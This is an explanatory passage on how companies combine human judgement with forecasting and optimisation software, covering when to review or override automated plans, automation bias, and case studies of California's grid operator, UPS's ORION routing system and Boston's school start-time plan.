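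The same arithmetic explains why halving the increases helped at the manufacturers. Shrinking adjustments improves accuracy when people have overreacted to useful information, but reduces it when they have underreacted, as the manufacturers' staff did with bad news.

### Why people make bad changes

Often there is no information to act on. Sales go up and down by chance, but Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had an explanation for every movement. They would explain a rise in sales before one price increase by saying customers had been stocking up, and the lack of a rise before the previous one by saying customers had been nervous about interest rates. The forecasters also studied the most recent movements closely and often ignored older data. One company gave its software no more than three years of history because "back then the trends were different".

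North's output shows how easily this happens. After the week when North made only 840 units, a planner could have attributed the drop to, say, the vacancy on the night shift and lowered the capacity figure for the following week, when North made 890. Unless the vacancy was new in the week of the drop, it was already affecting the output figures for the other weeks.

People may keep making harmful adjustments even when they are shown the harm. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which subjects kept adjusting forecasts although they saw on screen that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

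Over-optimistic changes to a forecast start from some real information. For example, a planner knows that a promotion is coming but overestimates its effect, often after listening to the marketing staff who designed it. This is harder to correct than guesswork because the planner is right to change the forecast and wrong only about how much. The problem also persists when people have a reason to be accurate. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) offered more than 6,000 American firms incentives for accurate sales forecasts over five years and still found bias, predictable errors and overconfidence, particularly in smaller firms.

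People sometimes have an incentive to make the wrong change. The drug manufacturer in the four-company study preferred forecasts that were too high, although its forecasters said their goal was accuracy. In an older study of a multinational, 92% of forecasters thought that company politics influenced their forecasts. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that recommends orders to store managers, found that managers delayed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. Part of the reason may be that an empty shelf in front of a customer is more embarrassing than surplus stock in a back room.

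Planners may also stop trusting software after seeing it make a mistake. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers correct errors from any forecasting system but react more strongly when they believe the system uses AI. They also make fewer adjustments as an algorithm improves, so the distrust isn't permanent. Reacting to a large error can be sensible, since the error may reveal something missing from the model. But if forecasts for a product typically miss by 100 units, a miss of 120 is no reason to change the next one.

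### When accuracy and profit part company

Fildes and Goodwin found that staff at the retailer in the four-company study were entering the amount of stock they wanted, which had to be enough for a busy week as well as an ordinary one, and calling it a forecast. This made the retailer look like the worst forecaster in the study. When its staff raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%.

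A less accurate forecast can be more profitable. Suppose customers are equally likely to want 700 or 900 units of Y each week, and the company has exactly the forecast number available. With a forecast of 800, the average percentage error is 12.7%. Raising the forecast to 900 increases the error to 14.3%, but the additional 100 units prevent a shortage in half of all weeks. Each of those units costs South $12 to make and saves a $30 penalty, so the higher forecast is worth an average of $900 a week more, minus the cost of storing 100 more units when demand is low.

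The better way to reach 900 is to leave the forecast at 800 and add the reserve of 100 separately. If the forecaster hides a reserve in the forecast and the optimiser then adds safety stock, the company pays for two reserves. Other people will also read the 900 as expected demand, and may hire staff or order components to match. The retailer's staff had also never worked out what risk of a shortage was acceptable, so nobody knew whether their reserves were too large or too small.

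Accuracy can also improve where little money is at stake. In the 2025 experiment, about nine-tenths of the observations were for parts with no sales. A perfect forecast for a part that nobody buys saves some storage, but one more sale of an expensive part may be worth far more. Merchants raised profit more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, although their effect on accuracy did not measurably differ between the two. A company that rewards planners for accuracy alone will therefore encourage them to work on the wrong products.

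### Working through one change

Suppose the forecast for the promotion is 800 units of Y. Just before the promotion starts, the supermarket phones South's planner to say it has dropped Y from the promotion in half its stores.

The planner first writes down the fact that the model lacks, in this case that half the stores have left the promotion. "Demand feels soft" wouldn't qualify. Many weak changes should be dropped at this point, because the planner can't name a fact that the software lacks. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against Your Better Judgment?*, concluded from a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies that many organisations would forecast better if they limited their changes.

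Next, the planner checks whether somebody has already adjusted for the news. The supermarket may also have told the sales team, which may have cut the forecast to 750. In that case the planner should take off only the remainder. None of the companies that Fildes and colleagues observed kept its sources of information separate, so their staff could easily count the same news twice.

The planner then estimates the size of the effect. The promotion was supposed to lift weekly demand from 600 to 800. If the stores are all alike, losing half of them will halve the lift, and demand will be 700. The stores may not be alike, so the planner should ask which ones have dropped out and check the records of similar earlier promotions, which are more useful here than a long discussion.

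This fact belongs in the forecast, so the planner lowers the forecast from 800 to 700 and reruns the plan. Splitting the 1,600 units by equal run-out time now gives 812 units of X and 788 of Y. The new plan makes only 12 fewer units of Y because South's capacity had already limited the old plan to 800. If the planner had instead cut Y by 100 units directly in the plan, the company would have been 100 units below its target, with 100 components at South and no plan to use them.

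Some facts can't be entered into the model because it has no input for them. If a customer insists on receiving X and Y on the same lorry, and the model doesn't represent lorries, the human planner has to fix that shipment in the plan and let the optimiser recompute the rest.

The change also needs an expiry date, in this case the last day of the promotion. Otherwise, the planner's reduction will still apply when the software's forecast returns to its usual 600, and the company will plan for 500.

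Finally, the company compares the error in the planner's forecast with the error in the original. Suppose customers buy 720 units of Y in the first week. The original forecast would have missed by 80 units and the planner's missed by 20, so the change removed 60 units of error. Forecasters call this forecast value added, and Manning's *Judgmental forecasting* treats it as the cornerstone of any planning process that relies on human judgement. The company should also calculate how much money the change saved. Neither plan would have left anyone short of Y, so the change made little difference that week beyond the $24 saved by moving 12 units of production from South to North.

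The result of one change proves very little, because a bad guess can turn out well. Twenty or thirty changes made for the same reason are more informative, if somebody recorded the reason. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed did it effectively. Three of those four had software with a space for notes, but their forecasters couldn't use the notes to explain what they had changed. A short list of reasons to choose from would probably work better than a blank space for notes.

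Overrides of the output are harder to score than forecasts, because nobody sees what would have happened under the original plan. The 2020 experiment solved this by ignoring merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores. A company with hundreds of shops can do the same in a few of them, but one with two plants has to rely on rerunning the old plan with actual demand.

The scores may also show that a planner should no longer have to make a particular change. If the supermarket drops stores from its promotions every month, and the planner's corrections are usually right, the company can ask for the store list in advance and feed it into the forecast directly.

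## Choosing which decisions reach a person

Working through one change, as South's planner did after the supermarket's call, might take half an hour. A network plan can contain thousands of lines, each giving the quantity of one product at one site in one week. In the four-company study, the retailer's four forecasters would each have needed over 100 hours a week to check their combined 26,000 forecasts at one minute each. Companies therefore let the software carry out most of the plan and send people only the exceptions, the parts that somebody should look at first.

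### When a review pays for itself

If a line is wrong, a reviewer may correct it and save the company money. If it is right, the reviewer may still change it and make it worse. The review takes time in either case, so it is worth doing only when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × h + c

The left side is the expected gain, which is the chance that the line is wrong (p) times the chance that the reviewer corrects it (d) times the loss this avoids (L). The right side is the expected harm plus the cost of the reviewer's time (c). The expected harm is the chance that the line is right times the chance that the reviewer spoils it (f) times the harm this does (h).

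Suppose a plan has 10,000 lines and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong lines they see, saving $500 each time, and introduce errors into 5% of the correct lines they see, losing $100 each time. Reviewing a line takes five minutes and costs $5. The company can review every line, or only the 1,000 that its software has flagged, which contain 120 of the 200 errors.

| | All 10,000 lines | 1,000 flagged lines | The other 9,000 |
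|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Gain from corrections | $60,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Harm to correct lines | $49,000 | $4,400 | $44,600 |
| Reviewers' time | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Net result | −$39,000 | +$26,600 | −$65,600 |

Checking everything catches more errors but loses $39,000. Even with unpaid reviewers, it would gain only $11,000, because they would introduce errors into 490 correct lines.

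With these figures, a review breaks even when p is about 3.3%. The company should compare that threshold with the error rate among the next lines it might add, not the average for the whole list. If the next 1,000 lines contain 40 errors, adding them gains $2,200. If they contain 30, adding them loses $850, even though 7.5% of the lines on the longer list would be wrong.

Reviewing 1,000 lines takes about 83 hours. If the planners have only 40 hours, they should rank the lines by expected net gain per minute of review. Reviewing a $500 line with a 10% chance of being wrong takes five minutes and has an expected net gain of $20.50. A $2,000 line with the same chance of error might take half an hour to review, at a cost of $30, for an expected net gain of $85.50. Reviewing six of the $500 lines takes the same half hour and has an expected net gain of $123.

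The formula treats every line as separate, but one wrong input can cause errors in many lines. If 40 of the 120 flagged errors come from North's nominal capacity of 1,000, reviewing them one at a time will correct about 24. Changing the capacity to 880 and rerunning the plan will correct all 40. Exceptions are therefore easier to handle when the software groups them by the input they depend on.

### What each trigger misses

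Nobody knows p for a particular line in advance, so companies use triggers, which are conditions that mark a line as an exception. The table shows five common triggers applied to the two-plant company.

| Trigger | An exception it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | An $8,000 delivery of components | Two hundred mistakes of $50 each |
| Distance from past plans | Output of Y rising from 600 to 800 | A mistake repeated every week |
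| Forecast uncertainty | Demand for Y in its first promotion | A promotion that the supermarket has just cancelled |
| Infeasibility | A target of 1,900 with capacity for 1,800 | A capacity figure that is too high |
| Irreversibility | Closing a production line | A small, reversible loss that recurs for months |

The money at stake affects both sides of the formula. If L rises from $500 to $5,000 and nothing else changes, a review pays for itself once p reaches 0.33%. But a reviewer who spoils a large order probably does more harm too. If h also rises tenfold, to $1,000, the threshold is 1.8%.

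Distance from a standard works best when the standard is reliable. Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser that alerts investors when their portfolio has moved too far from a target they chose themselves. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, reports their finding that keeping the investor in charge cost very little compared with full automation. A supply plan has no such fixed target. Last week's plan may have been wrong, and a promotion should change it.

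Forecast uncertainty has a different weakness. Software usually estimates it from past errors, so South's forecast can have a narrow range on the morning the supermarket phones to cancel. Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious but not more likely, so it is more useful for deciding when a review must happen. A chipmaker should check a doubtful wafer order before production starts, because it can't turn the finished wafers into a different product.

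Combining triggers helps, but some errors pass all five, such as North's overstated capacity of 1,000 units. The plan built on it was feasible in the model and looked the same as the previous week's. It involved no unusual sum or irreversible step, and nobody had entered any uncertainty about the capacity. The triggers used the same figure as the optimiser, so they could not reveal that it was wrong.

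Contradictions can expose some of these hidden errors. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on loan applications, described in the same overview, in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. People added much more value when they treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. A planner can look for similar signs, such as a plant that misses its plan by about the same amount every week.

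### Checking lines at random

Comparing plans with results finds some hidden errors, but only after they have cost money. Others never cause an obvious failure. A warehouse with too much stock, for example, serves every customer on time. To estimate how many errors the triggers miss, the company has to review a random sample of the lines they did not flag.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged lines loses money in the short run. The 9,000 unflagged lines contain 80 errors, a rate of 0.9%, so reviewing 300 of them costs about $2,200 more than it saves. About $1,500 of that loss comes from reviewers making correct lines worse. The company can avoid much of this if reviewers only note what they would change, and a second person checks each note before anyone alters the plan.

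The company also has to allow for the errors that reviewers overlook. If they find six errors in the 300 lines and normally catch 60%, the sample probably contained about ten. That is 3.3%, the break-even rate, which would suggest that the triggers are missing many errors. Six errors could be due to chance, so the company should pool several weeks of samples before changing anything. If reviewers find none in 300 lines, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.7% of the unflagged lines are wrong.

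The 60% is an estimate too. An analyst can test it by adding 50 lines with known errors to the reviewers' list, counting how many they correct, and removing those lines before the plan takes effect. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell the test lines, the random lines and the lines the software flagged apart, or they may concentrate on the flagged ones.

Random samples matter even more if the company trains software to predict which lines are wrong. Software trained only on lines that people have reviewed would learn to find errors like those the old triggers caught, because it would have no examples of other errors.

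### Why reviewers approve wrong lines

A person who is sent a wrong line may not correct it. They may accept it because a machine produced it, a mistake known as automation bias. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, by Liel and Zalmanson, describes four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers sorted images with help from an AI system. A substantial share of the workers followed wrong recommendations, even though the tasks were straightforward.

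The usual explanations for why people follow a machine's recommendations are that they trust its judgement over their own or want to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people also feel social pressure to follow a system their workplace treats as legitimate. If so, telling reviewers to pay more attention may not be enough.

But people don't accept every mistake. A 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues examined a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault sometimes gave staff incorrect risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong.

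Fear of blame can also stop people from correcting a line they believe is wrong. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who expects an extra penalty for a mistake made by going against the software's advice. Suppose the software recommends a reserve of Y. The reserve costs $100 if nobody needs it, and a shortage without it costs $400, so the company should skip the reserve if the chance of a shortage is below 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 20%.

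Now suppose South's planner would also be blamed for a shortage after rejecting the advice, and dreads this as much as a $500 loss. The planner will skip the reserve only if the chance is below 100 ÷ (100 + 400 + 500), or 10%. If the planner's own information puts the chance at 15%, they will build the reserve, at an expected cost to the company of $85 instead of the $60 expected from skipping it. A rule that every override triggers an audit could have this effect. McLaughlin and Spiess show that giving no recommendation in the most uncertain cases can improve decisions, because the person then has no default to follow.

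A heavy workload probably also makes reviewers less careful. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Algorithm Reliance*, by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers with or without an algorithm's advice. Participants were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. They became faster than people without an algorithm only when both conditions held. Participants working under both conditions increasingly defaulted to the advice in later rounds and worked especially quickly.

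With a good algorithm, this saved time and improved the recommendations. Participants with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with no algorithm. The experiment measured reliance, quality and speed, not how often people caught a wrong recommendation. It therefore gives only indirect evidence that workload lowers d, because a reviewer who defaults to the software's answer can't correct it.

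Even a small fall in d can make a longer list a mistake. Adding the second 1,000 lines, with their 40 errors, should raise the gain from $26,600 to $28,800 if reviewers still correct 60% of errors when they have twice as much to read. If they correct only 45%, the gain is only $16,800. The longer list is worse than the shorter one once d drops below about 57%, so the company should measure d again whenever it adds a trigger.

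### Asking for the missing fact

Reviewers often have one useful fact but a poor sense of what the final number should be. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) therefore suggest that companies ask reviewers for what they call a private information adjustment instead of a forecast. This is the amount by which the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for information that only the reviewer has.

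This helps because a person's forecast contains two kinds of random error. To forecast total demand for Y, South's planner has to interpret past sales and judge the effect of the stores that dropped out. Suppose the first task typically adds an error of 60 units and the second an error of 30. If the errors are independent, a full forecast will typically miss by about 67 units. If the planner is asked only about the stores, the software handles the past sales and the planner's error falls to 30 units.

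Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage grows as people use public data less consistently and shrinks as they use their private information less consistently. It disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions, though neither group had the experience of a planner who has known a customer for years.

People need to know what the forecast already includes before they can say what is missing. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time. If the algorithm forecasts 800 and a person has news that justifies 700, splitting the difference gives 750, which is too high. In a week with no news, the same person will move a good forecast of 600 to 630 because their own guess is 660. Telling people which inputs the algorithm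 used helped them see when a change was justified.

A company can also test whether a planner's judgement adds anything. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes doing this with cases that the algorithm can't tell apart. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units for each of 100 weeks with nearly identical data. If sales average 640 in the weeks when the planner expected more and 560 when the planner expected less, the planner has information that isn't in the data. If sales average 600 in both groups, the company can stop asking the planner about such weeks.

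### Learning from people's changes

Past overrides can show where people are likely to depart from the plan again. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied Alibaba warehouses where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too hard to follow exactly, or the workers preferred not to follow them.

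The researchers trained software to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this cut the share that workers still moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Packing time doesn't measure the extra cardboard and lorry space that larger boxes use.

Predicting an override is different from deciding whether it is right. Software trained to imitate the manufacturers' forecasters would learn to raise forecasts too often. If people override a plan because they can't carry it out, the company should make the plan simpler. If they have better information, the company should collect it. If they are biased, the company may need to block the override.

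The fashion retailer Zalando tested the last option. An algorithm sets its prices, but managers can choose deeper discounts. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked these changes by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. Their first experiment lasted 15 days and covered the lower-ranked half of the changes, on about 33,000 products. Blocking these changes raised profit on those products by 237% but reduced revenue by 60%.

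A second experiment blocked every human change across 650,000 products. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the higher-ranked half of the changes reduced profit. Blocking the lower-ranked half appeared to raise it, though this time the result was not statistically significant. The ranking therefore seems useful for deciding which human changes to review. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, so the profit figures may not include the cost of clearing unsold clothes.

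### Advice that people will only partly follow

A recommendation that saves money when people follow all of it can lose money when they follow only part. Suppose the optimiser proposes using up South's stock of Y this week and running an extra shift next week to replace it. This saves $1,000 if South's planner does both, but costs $1,500 in shortages if the planner uses the stock and does not run the extra shift. A simpler plan saves $700 if the planner follows it and nothing otherwise. If planners complete either plan 80% of the time, the first saves an average of $500 and the second $560. The first saves more only if that rate is above about 83%.

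Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024) model this problem as a sequence of decisions. At each step the person may follow the recommendation or return to a baseline policy that represents their usual behaviour. The algorithm searches for advice that still works well when people sometimes depart from it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* explains that the best policy for a machine to carry out may be poor advice for a person.

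Algorithmic advice can also leave people to decide the cases they handle well. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online hiring game in which 1,083 participants made 25 decisions each. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were.

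Without advice, people made the right choice 69.5% of the time. Advice from the algorithm that would have been most accurate on its own raised this to 76.2%, about the same as the algorithm's accuracy alone. The researchers then designed the advice for sales and communications applicants only, expecting people to ignore it for engineers. This changed the recommendation for one of the five personality types, and accuracy rose to 81.6%.

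The participants had an explanation of the algorithm and a chart showing which combinations of job and personality made a good hire. A company rarely knows so precisely what its planners know. It could start with cases where the division of work between algorithm and planner is clear, for instance by calculating recommendations for ordinary weeks and asking South's planner to decide about promotions.

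Making the advice more extreme is a riskier way to allow for partial compliance. Garcia and colleagues (2025), summarised in the same overview, studied hotel managers who could easily leave a room price unchanged. The pricing algorithm's recommendations were exaggerated to prompt more changes, but managers still updated prices too rarely. Although the managers had valuable private information, letting the algorithm set prices by itself would have done better because it would have removed the delay. Exception lists carry a similar risk if a line stays at last week's quantity until somebody opens it.

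### Setting a limit once

A person can also set a limit that the software applies to every line, which takes much less attention than reviewing each one. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses when such a limit helps. In the simplest case, the limit is a cap, and the company uses the smaller of the cap and the algorithm's decision. The cap can't do harm if it is always at or above the best decision, but a very high cap never takes effect. A cap that is too low overrides the algorithm even when the algorithm is right.

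A slightly wrong cap can improve forecasts when the algorithm has little data and worsen them when it has a lot. Suppose weekly demand for Y has a true average of 600 units and a standard deviation of 100. The software forecasts average demand by averaging past weeks, and a planner caps the forecast at 570. With four weeks of data, the uncapped forecast is typically off by 50 units. The cap prevents overestimates and cuts the mean squared error by about a quarter, even though it is 30 units too low. With 100 weeks of data, the uncapped forecast is typically off by only 10 units. The cap then holds almost every forecast at 570, which makes the mean squared error about nine times as large.

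Chen and colleagues conclude that a fixed human limit usually brings no benefit once an algorithm has enough data to approach the best decision. They identify three exceptions: when the algorithm leaves out something important, such as a competitor; when it assumes the wrong relationship between quantities; and when its data contains errors.

More data won't solve the first problem. Suppose a shop sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If the two shops have always charged the same price, sales will appear to equal 100 minus the price, and an algorithm without the rival's prices will recommend $50. If the rival now charges $40, the shop will sell 40 units at $50 and take $2,000. A manager who matches the rival will sell 60 units at $40 and take $2,400.

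A pricing algorithm can make similar mistakes if it assumes the wrong relationship, for example that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. Chen and colleagues show that keeping the price within the range that earned the most profit in the past can limit the damage. A cap can also limit the damage from faulty data. If weekly sales are 600 for four weeks and a clerk enters one figure as 6,000, the average becomes 1,950, and a cap of 1,000 stops the worst of the error from reaching the factory.

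These are mathematical results for simple forecasting and pricing models, so they don't show how well real managers choose their limits. Zalando's algorithm already limits weekly price changes and discounts. Huelden and colleagues believe that some of the managers' most profitable changes went beyond such limits for good reason.

A line that has reached a limit is therefore worth reviewing. If a line reaches its limit once, somebody may have mistyped a sales figure. If a cap of 570 units holds down the forecast every week while customers keep buying about 600, the planner should remove the cap.

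## How power grids, delivery fleets and school transport divide the work

A planner who suspects that a cap is too low can usually raise it before next week's run, but the operators of California's power grid may have only minutes to correct a plan, and a parcel driver leaves the depot as soon as the van is full. Boston's school district had months to choose new school hours, yet it abandoned its optimised timetable within weeks of approving it. People stepped in for different reasons in each case, because the grid model represents some reliability limits poorly, the first delivery routes did not reflect what drivers knew, and many families in Boston rejected the trade-off the district had made for them.

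### California's power grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for most of the state. Power companies offer electricity at stated prices. An optimiser chooses which plants to start and how much each should generate, so that supply meets forecast demand at the lowest cost without overloading the transmission lines. CAISO runs the optimiser a day ahead, before each hour, every 15 minutes and every 5 minutes.

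Operators can override the result by sending a plant a manual instruction (an "exceptional dispatch"). CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, in its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), puts the energy from these instructions at 0.41% of demand in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. More than half of it came from plants that operators had told to start up or keep running at their lowest level. Operators often did this to keep the grid's voltage steady, because the day-ahead model leaves out some reliability requirements. Other instructions were unrelated to gaps in the model, such as those for testing new plants before they began commercial operation.

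Exceptional dispatches added $8.4 million in payments above market prices, about 0.1% of the $8.45 billion that wholesale electricity cost in CAISO's area that year.

Operators can also block an instruction before it reaches a plant. They may need to because a faulty meter reading has led the model to shut down a plant that the grid needs, or because the software handles some equipment badly, such as plants that store energy by pumping water uphill. Shutdown orders made up about 63% of the start, stop and reconfiguration instructions that CAISO's operators blocked in 2025. Operators can block a whole 5-minute plan if it looks wrong, and they did so about a third more often in 2025 than in 2024. The software can also block a plan by itself, for example when demand appears to halve from one interval to the next.

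Operators make a much larger intervention before the optimiser runs. Solar output fades in the early evening while demand stays high, so other plants must raise their output quickly. When operators think the model will leave too few plants ready, they raise the demand forecast. Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 megawatts in the 15-minute market, equal to 3% of the year's peak demand, and the optimiser scheduled enough plants to meet the higher figure. In the 5-minute market they added only about 430 megawatts, which left much of the extra capacity free to respond if demand jumped or a plant failed.

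The evening additions were about 400 megawatts smaller than in the previous two years, but the largest average morning addition rose from about 70 megawatts to 770. The monitor describes CAISO as an outlier among the grids in its real-time market for both the size and the frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

The monitor criticises this "extremely large load bias" partly because it contributes to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute one. CAISO already buys flexible capacity as a separate product, which should make the bias unnecessary. But that product covers only about 15 minutes ahead, and the price of extra upward capacity rose above zero in just 0.4% of intervals in 2025, so the product rarely changed which plants ran.

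Market prices also fail to reward plants for getting ready early. Suppose a plant has to start at 5 p.m. to be available at 7. The optimiser's 5 p.m. run includes the cost of this early start in its forecast price for 7 p.m., but CAISO pays plants only the price for the current interval. By 7 p.m. the plant is already running, so the optimiser treats the cost as spent and leaves it out of the price. The monitor therefore wants CAISO to buy spare capacity further ahead, for example one to four hours, and sees no other workable way to reduce the operators' reliance on inflated forecasts.

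That would move the operators' margin into the model, but CAISO would still have to decide its size, and a formula can produce a larger margin than the operators would choose. The monitor's *Department of Market Monitoring Update* (2024) describes a change in how CAISO set a similar margin in its day-ahead process. In May 2023 CAISO began a trial of much smaller additions. At the end of June it switched to a statistical rule meant to cover 97.5% of forecast errors, and the additions rose to very high levels. Operators cut them sharply in December. In 2025 CAISO used the 97.5% level on 4% of days and added nothing on 52%.

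The monitor points out that the rule covers only errors in forecasts of demand, solar and wind, while operators also consider fire danger, imports and the possible loss of a plant. The rule also assumes that CAISO must arrange all its protection a day ahead, although operators can still bring in more capacity later.

None of this proves that 1,400 megawatts is too much. The monitor can measure how a margin affects prices, but nobody can observe the blackouts it prevented. An operator who removes the margin also risks far more blame than one who keeps it, so the habit could persist even if the model improved.

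### UPS's delivery routes

The parcel company UPS uses a system called ORION to choose the order in which each driver visits the day's customers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company built it for 55,000 American drivers, who typically make 140 to 160 stops a day. Planners still decide which van takes which packages. While staff load the vans, ORION recalculates every route from scratch once a minute so that drivers can leave immediately. One wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year.

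The first version of ORION looked for the cheapest route that met every promised delivery time. Laboratory tests showed savings, but a team that followed the routes by car for several months concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The order of stops changed from day to day and didn't account for how staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have had to hunt for packages at each stop. ORION also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when they expected a driver to collect packages. Some addresses were in the wrong place on the map. The regular routes had also let drivers work around local problems, such as the crowd outside a school when classes end.

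UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project. The company had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a good route. The team therefore took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, built many versions of it by hand and compared them.

They found what they needed in the base route, a path through all the streets in an area that UPS's engineers had drawn up and drivers roughly followed. Some streets have no deliveries on a given day, so the same customer might come third on Monday and tenth on Tuesday. UPS used past deliveries to set an earliest and a latest preferred position for each customer, and added a penalty for going outside that range. In simplified form, ORION now had to

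minimise travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + position penalties

Suppose a customer usually comes between third and tenth on a route, and the penalty is $0.50 for each place outside that range. Moving the customer to fourteenth adds $2, so ORION will do it only if that saves more than $2 elsewhere. ORION can give up some distance for a more familiar route, unlike the parcel carrier's load-planning model, which put trailer capacity strictly ahead of staying close to a reference plan. UPS also raised the cost of left turns and of zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

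Planners can change these inputs. At Christmas, when the vans are heavily loaded, they can narrow the position ranges to keep drivers closer to the base route. On congested routes, they can set ORION to schedule arrivals well before the promised time. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS still encourages drivers to use their own judgement.

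On average, ORION adjusts the base route better than drivers do. In one example it cut 30 miles from a driver's route, mainly by visiting two neighbourhoods once each instead of twice. But Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers can beat it, sometimes because the data are wrong, and that it misses things a person would easily notice. They don't say how often drivers depart from its sequence.

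ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy, and had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 drivers were using it, which the company planned for the end of 2016. UPS also forecast that its drivers would travel 100 million fewer miles a year, or about 7 fewer miles per driver per working day. Levis, quoted in Transport Topics, valued a reduction of one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year. At that rate, 7 miles would be worth about $350 million a year, which is consistent with UPS's forecast savings.

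A finance group outside the project verified the savings, but the algorithm didn't produce all of them. Staff spent an average of six days preparing each route, correcting maps and data and training the people who would use it. Planners also improved the base routes after seeing what ORION did with them. UPS tracked each depot before and after the change, but Holland and colleagues describe no comparison group.

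UPS has since announced a version of ORION that recalculates routes during the day as traffic, pickups and orders change, and says the system covers more than 66,000 routes. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* describes a companion tool that gives drivers turn-by-turn directions, including to pickup points far from a building's main entrance, the sort of detail that only drivers used to know. The 2017 savings figures predate the version that recalculates during the day, so they don't include any savings from it.

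### Boston's school hours

A school district's transport bill depends on when its schools start. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that many districts spread start times across the morning to reuse buses. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If all three start at 8:15, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:15, 8:15 and 9:15, ten buses may be able to serve all three. A district that moves its high school out of the earliest slot then has to move another school into it or pay for more buses.

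Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won a competition that Boston Public Schools launched in 2016 to find better bus routes. Their algorithm assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. The paper *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the algorithm cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. According to The 74, an education news site, the algorithm did in 30 minutes work that had taken ten staff 3,000 hours. These gains came before any change to school hours.

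The district also worked with the MIT team on new start times. It wanted to get younger children home before sunset, limit transport costs, and have teenagers start later, because research links extra sleep to better learning. Under the plan, the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to more than 94% (Associated Press, 2017).

Those later starts meant that other children would start earlier. WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would change their hours and that some elementary schools would open at 7:15. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* describes many families whose schools were to start two hours earlier.

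The Boston School Committee approved the plan unanimously in early December 2017. Parents protested that earlier dismissals would force them to pay for more after-school care. One father told the local television station WHDH that a 2 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*). The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour.

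Some parents also thought the plan broke the district's own rules. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students, but WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes one such school, the Henderson, that was due to open much earlier. The Henderson also taught high-school students, who were supposed to start later.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. In a letter to families, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), he conceded that it had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended.

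The plan can reasonably be defended, because the old timetable had losers too. They included the 73% of older students who started before 8 a.m., and Chang said the timetable still contained "institutional inequities". A family that stands to lose two hours of childcare has more reason to protest than one whose teenager would sleep a little longer, so the protests don't prove that most families were worse off. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive that when a change hurts your own children, "it is hard to see the big picture".

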